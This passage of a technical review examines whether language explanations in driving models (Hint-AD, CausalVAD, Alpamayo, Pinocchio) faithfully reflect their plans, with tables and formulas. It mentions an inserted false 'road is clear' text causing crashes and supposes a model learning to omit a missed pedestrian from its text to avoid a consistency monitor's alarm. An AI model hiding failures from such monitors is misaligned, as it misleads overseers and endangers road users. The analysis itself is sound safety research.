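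Ding and colleagues trained the module to read these inputs with four additional tasks: counting the detected objects, locating one, giving its velocity and listing the planned positions. They then measured how far its answers were from UniAD's results, and compared the module with a version that did not receive UniAD's intermediate results.

| What the text states | Error with UniAD's results | Error without them |
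|---|---|---|
| Number of objects of each type | 2.36 | 5.82 |
| Position of an object | 1.22 m | 10.01 m |
| Velocity of an object | 0.51 m/s | 1.98 m/s |
| Planned position after 2 s | 2.98 m | 10.12 m |

The text clearly follows UniAD's results more closely when the module receives them as input. But it misstates the planned position by almost 3 metres, even though the input includes the coordinates. UniAD's plans are on average only about 1 metre from the human driver's path, so a text that reported where the human went would probably have described UniAD's plan more accurately.

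Ding and colleagues collected Nu-X, a set of human-written descriptions and reasons for the 34,000 key frames of nuScenes. They removed one kind of information at a time and scored the explanations' similarity to these texts with CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive wording.

| Information removed | CIDEr with UniAD | CIDEr with VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Tracked objects | 19.5 | 20.0 |
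| Forecasts | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Planned positions | 20.8 | 18.8 |

Most of the inputs improved the score, although removing the forecasts raised it slightly with UniAD. The planned positions also helped the module name the driving command, such as "turn right and keep speed". Removing them lowered its accuracy from 83.0% to 79.1% with UniAD and from 82.3% to 77.8% with VAD.

These ablations show what the language module uses, but the planner may use something else. The scoring is also poorly suited to studying faithfulness, because it compares the generated text with reference texts that explain the human driver's behaviour. If UniAD mistakenly planned to turn right and Hint-AD reported this correctly, the text would lose points.

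If Hint-AD were connected to the two invented models from the pedestrian example, it would receive the same box and plan from both and write "The car is slowing because a pedestrian is in the lane" for both. That explanation would be true of the chain model but false of the fork model, where the box had no effect on the plan. Text that is faithful to the boxes is therefore faithful to the decision only if the decision depends on the boxes.

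With VAD, the language module may lack information about a road user that the planner used, because Ding and colleagues give it only road users detected with a confidence of at least 0.5, and VAD's planner has no such cut-off.

Ding and colleagues tested only whether Hint-AD's explanations agreed with the driving model's outputs. To test whether the explanations are faithful, a researcher could delete one pedestrian's query and record both the plan and the explanation. If the new explanation no longer mentions the pedestrian but the plan stays the same, the original explanation was probably wrong about the cause.

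### Explaining a trajectory after the planner has chosen it

Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues at Nissan (2024) objected that earlier systems described only a car's current or past actions. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* presents their system, which bases its explanations mainly on the planned trajectory. It draws this trajectory as a line, coloured red where the car will be fast and green where it will be slow, and adds the lane lines and road boundaries. A vision-language model combines the drawing with the front camera image and writes an action and a reason, such as "I will slow down" and "Because the front vehicle is stopped".

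The researchers trained and tested it on about two hours of driving in urban Japan, with human-written captions. They compared three ways of combining the camera image with the drawing. The scores measure overlap with these captions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the system combines the two | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joins features from two separate images | 0.417 | 0.290 |
| Draws the trajectory over the camera image | 0.478 | 0.277 |
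| Uses attention between the two images | 0.483 | 0.340 |

Drawing the trajectory over the camera image improved the description of the action but made the reason slightly worse. Yamazaki and colleagues think the lines covered some of the vehicles and pedestrians that the model needed to give a reason.

The result fits the different sources of the two sentences. The system can read the action from the trajectory, so "I will slow down" can faithfully report the plan. But its inputs don't include the planner's internal results, so it has to guess the reason from what the image shows of the street. Huang and colleagues' labelling model was in the same position when it was given the recorded path, and it often invented a justification.

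In one test scene, the car was slowing for congestion, but all three versions generated the explanation that it would accelerate because the vehicle in front was accelerating. A single image didn't show how that vehicle was moving. The stated action was also wrong, even though the system had the planned trajectory, so access to the plan does not guarantee a correct report of it.

Hint-AD has better evidence for its reasons than the Nissan system because it receives what UniAD or VAD detected. Neither Hint-AD nor the Nissan system can affect the car, since both write their text after the plan is made. It would be useful to give the Nissan system the same image with two different trajectories, to see how readily it justifies whichever one it gets.

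### Removing misleading correlations from VAD

Tang and colleagues argue that a modular network is a good basis for explanation only if the connections between its modules are causal. They designed the training of their model, CausalVAD, to make these connections causal. For example, other cars mostly brake at intersections, so VAD might learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and react too little when a car brakes elsewhere. The intersection is a *confounder*, something related to both the planner's input and the correct plan.

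The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, averages over the confounder Z according to how common each of its values is overall:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | s, z) P(z)

Suppose the human driver brakes behind a braking car 90% of the time at intersections and 60% elsewhere. Intersections make up 80% of the scenes with a braking car but only 20% of all scenes. A network trained on the recordings will learn a braking rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. The adjusted rate weights intersections by their share of all scenes, which gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, so it doesn't depend on where braking cars appeared in the recordings.

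Nobody can list every confounder in real traffic, so Tang and colleagues ran a trained VAD model over the whole training set and grouped its queries into typical contexts, 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for road users' motion. Their model, CausalVAD, estimates how much of each query is predictable from these contexts and subtracts some of that predictable part before the query reaches the next module. Another component corrects the labels of objects and map elements in a similar way.

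Compared with the smaller version of VAD, CausalVAD reduced the average L2 error on nuScenes from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. The driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 42.73 to 49.83.

These are good results for a driving model, but they don't show that its boxes explain its plans. The formula requires all the relevant confounders, and 19 typical contexts computed from VAD's own queries may miss many of them. None of the groups represents the car's speed directly, which may be why CausalVAD's error still grew about ninefold when Tang and colleagues set the speed reading to zero.

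The researchers also show a scene in which a vehicle cuts in. CausalVAD's attention concentrates on that vehicle and the car slows, while the smaller VAD attends mostly to the car's own past path. This is encouraging, but attention can miss what determines a plan. The researchers intervened on the trained model only through its speed input, although the method's description uses the word "intervention". They did not remove the other vehicle's query to check whether the car would still slow.

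### Rewards for consistency in Alpamayo

In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to improve both the training texts and the match between text and trajectory. For each recording, annotators first listed possible causes using only the two seconds before the decision. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a reason using only the causes already listed, so they could not attribute a stop to a pedestrian who appeared afterwards. A language model following a similar procedure produced most of the labels. It received the driver's future path to identify the decision, so it could still look for a cause to fit a known outcome.

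The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model generated several texts and trajectories for the same scene, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A large language model gave one reward, based on how well the text matched the reference reason. A simple program gave another, for consistency, by converting the trajectory into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and comparing them with the behaviour described in the text. This reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise.

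Wang and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on a small model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Text quality (0 to 5) | Consistency | Average error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same plus safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

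When training rewarded only the quality of the text, the explanations became more convincing but matched the trajectories less often. A developer who graded only the text would have missed the mismatch. Adding the consistency reward fixed it and also made the trajectories more accurate.

The reward measures agreement between the text and the driving decision, which can be high whether the text influences the decision or both have a common cause. Wang and colleagues measured agreement before and after training but did not edit the text to see whether the decision changed, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 does not show that the text gained influence.

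Not all public versions of Alpamayo-R1 were trained with the consistency reward. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the documentation for the first released weights, that version had no reinforcement learning. NVIDIA had renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1, so researchers who downloaded "Alpamayo-R1" tested a model without the reward, and the mismatches between its explanations and its driving are not evidence that the reward fails.

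NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and credits this training with improvements, but does not list the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues credited it with Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to edited text, though their comparison could not isolate its effect. The later Alpamayo 2 Super was also trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

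### Pinocchio and a stricter check of the text

A text can match the trajectory and still give a poor reason. "Slow down because of the red light" matches a braking car even if the light is green. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained their critic, Pinocchio, to check five links:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the chosen manoeuvre
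- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, label examples of each link as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 texts that four people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority roughly 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The researchers then trained a smaller model, the critic, on Gemini's labels. The critic was about 87% accurate on new examples, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

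During reinforcement learning, the driving model received

reward = −ADE + Σ λ log c

where ADE is the distance from the human driver's path, c is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent, and λ sets the weight of that link. A further term rewarded the correct text format. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. A text counts as consistent only if all five links pass.

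| Training | Average error | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Language model grades the text | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points over training for accuracy alone, but was about 15 centimetres less accurate. It beat the simpler grader by only four points on consistency, and the simpler grader did better on whether the description fitted the scene. Gemini supplied the critic's labels and also graded the results, so any systematic error in its judgement would affect both.

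Another version in the study, ADE-Swap, came closer to training the trajectory to depend on the reasoning, because its reward used counterfactual swaps of the reasoning. It reached an average error of 4.20 metres and a consistency of 43.9%, about the same as training for accuracy. The consistency score measures agreement between the text and the trajectory, so the text may have gained influence over the trajectory without raising the score. Only an editing test could show whether it gained that influence.

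Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the text and the trajectory were appropriate responses.

| Model | Text responded | Trajectory responded | Both, for the same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio training | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy training | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
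| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5. But there are so few scenes that 7.6% is five cases and 4.6% is three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the other columns, the trajectory of the model trained with Pinocchio responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its text did so in 12, so in at least nine scenes the trajectory responded but the text did not. If Gemini judged these cases correctly, information from the images reached the trajectory without passing through the stated reason.

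### Checking a manoeuvre before driving it

Peng and co-workers introduced Counterfactual VLA in 2025. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model proposes a manoeuvre, then reasons in text about what would happen if the car carried it out. If the outcome looks unsafe, the model writes a corrected manoeuvre, which guides the trajectory. Peng and co-workers report more accurate and safer trajectories.

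This design lets an investigator compare the original proposal with the correction. If the text affects the trajectory, replacing the corrected manoeuvre with the original one should bring back the unsafe trajectory. Better driving scores can't confirm that effect, since the extra training on difficult scenes may have improved the trajectories directly. "Counterfactual" here refers to outcomes that the model imagines, not to an experiment on its text. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this model and note that designs like it may behave differently from those they did test.

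### The risk of letting text control the car

Text that has more influence on a model's driving explains its decisions better, but is also more dangerous when false, as shown by Alpamayo-1.5's crashes with the inserted "road is clear" message.

A simple formula makes the trade-off visible. Return to the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and suppose the images call for a plan of 21 metres while a false text, "The road is clear", calls for 30. If the text has weight w, the planned distance is

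21(1 − w) + 30w = 21 + 9w

Giving the text more weight makes it a better explanation of the plan but also increases the damage a false sentence can do. The false text adds 0.9 metres to the plan at a weight of 0.1, but 8.1 metres at a weight of 0.9, so that the plan ends less than a metre from the pedestrian.

A high weight on the text can also protect a pedestrian, if the text correctly mentions one that the planner misses in the images. Whether strong influence from the text makes a car safer therefore depends on which source is more reliable when the two disagree. Wagner and colleagues found that in rare situations the text was usually more reliable.

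Other evidence favours not letting the text control the car. When the car was within 10 metres of a red light and ORION's text mentioned the light, the text gave the right colour only 54.0% of the time. Alpamayo-1.5's text was right 87.3% of the time, in a simulator whose images were unlike those it was trained on. A car that strictly followed either model's text would be dangerous. ORION's plans depend only weakly on what its text says, which makes its explanations unreliable but also stops many of the nonexistent objects it describes from causing needless braking.

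A separate description can also serve as a check on the plan. If the text mentions a pedestrian but the trajectory continues at full speed, a monitor can raise an alarm. In *Drive the Thoughts*, plans that mismatched their descriptions were unsafe far more often than plans that matched. Training for consistency makes these alarms rarer, but not always by improving the driving. A model could learn to leave the pedestrian out of its text whenever it fails to brake, which would remove the alarm without making the plan safer. In a strict chain, a missed pedestrian is missing from both the text and the plan, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

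Speed is another argument for connecting the explanation only loosely to the planner. Alpamayo-R1 takes about 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, including 70 to write the text. A similar model without reasoning takes 29. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 0.7 metres while Alpamayo-R1 writes the text. Hint-AD takes even longer to write its text, 1.23 seconds on a data-centre processor, but UniAD has finished planning by then, so the explanation does not delay the car.

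Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the trajectory module, or limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. A detector needs its own reliable view of the street, which might be more useful if connected directly to the planner. Limits on influence are easier to build. A rule like Jain and colleagues' could only remove or shorten candidate paths, so a false "road is clear" could not make the car go faster. False reasons to stop, like Alpamayo-1.5's invented speed bumps, would still be a problem.
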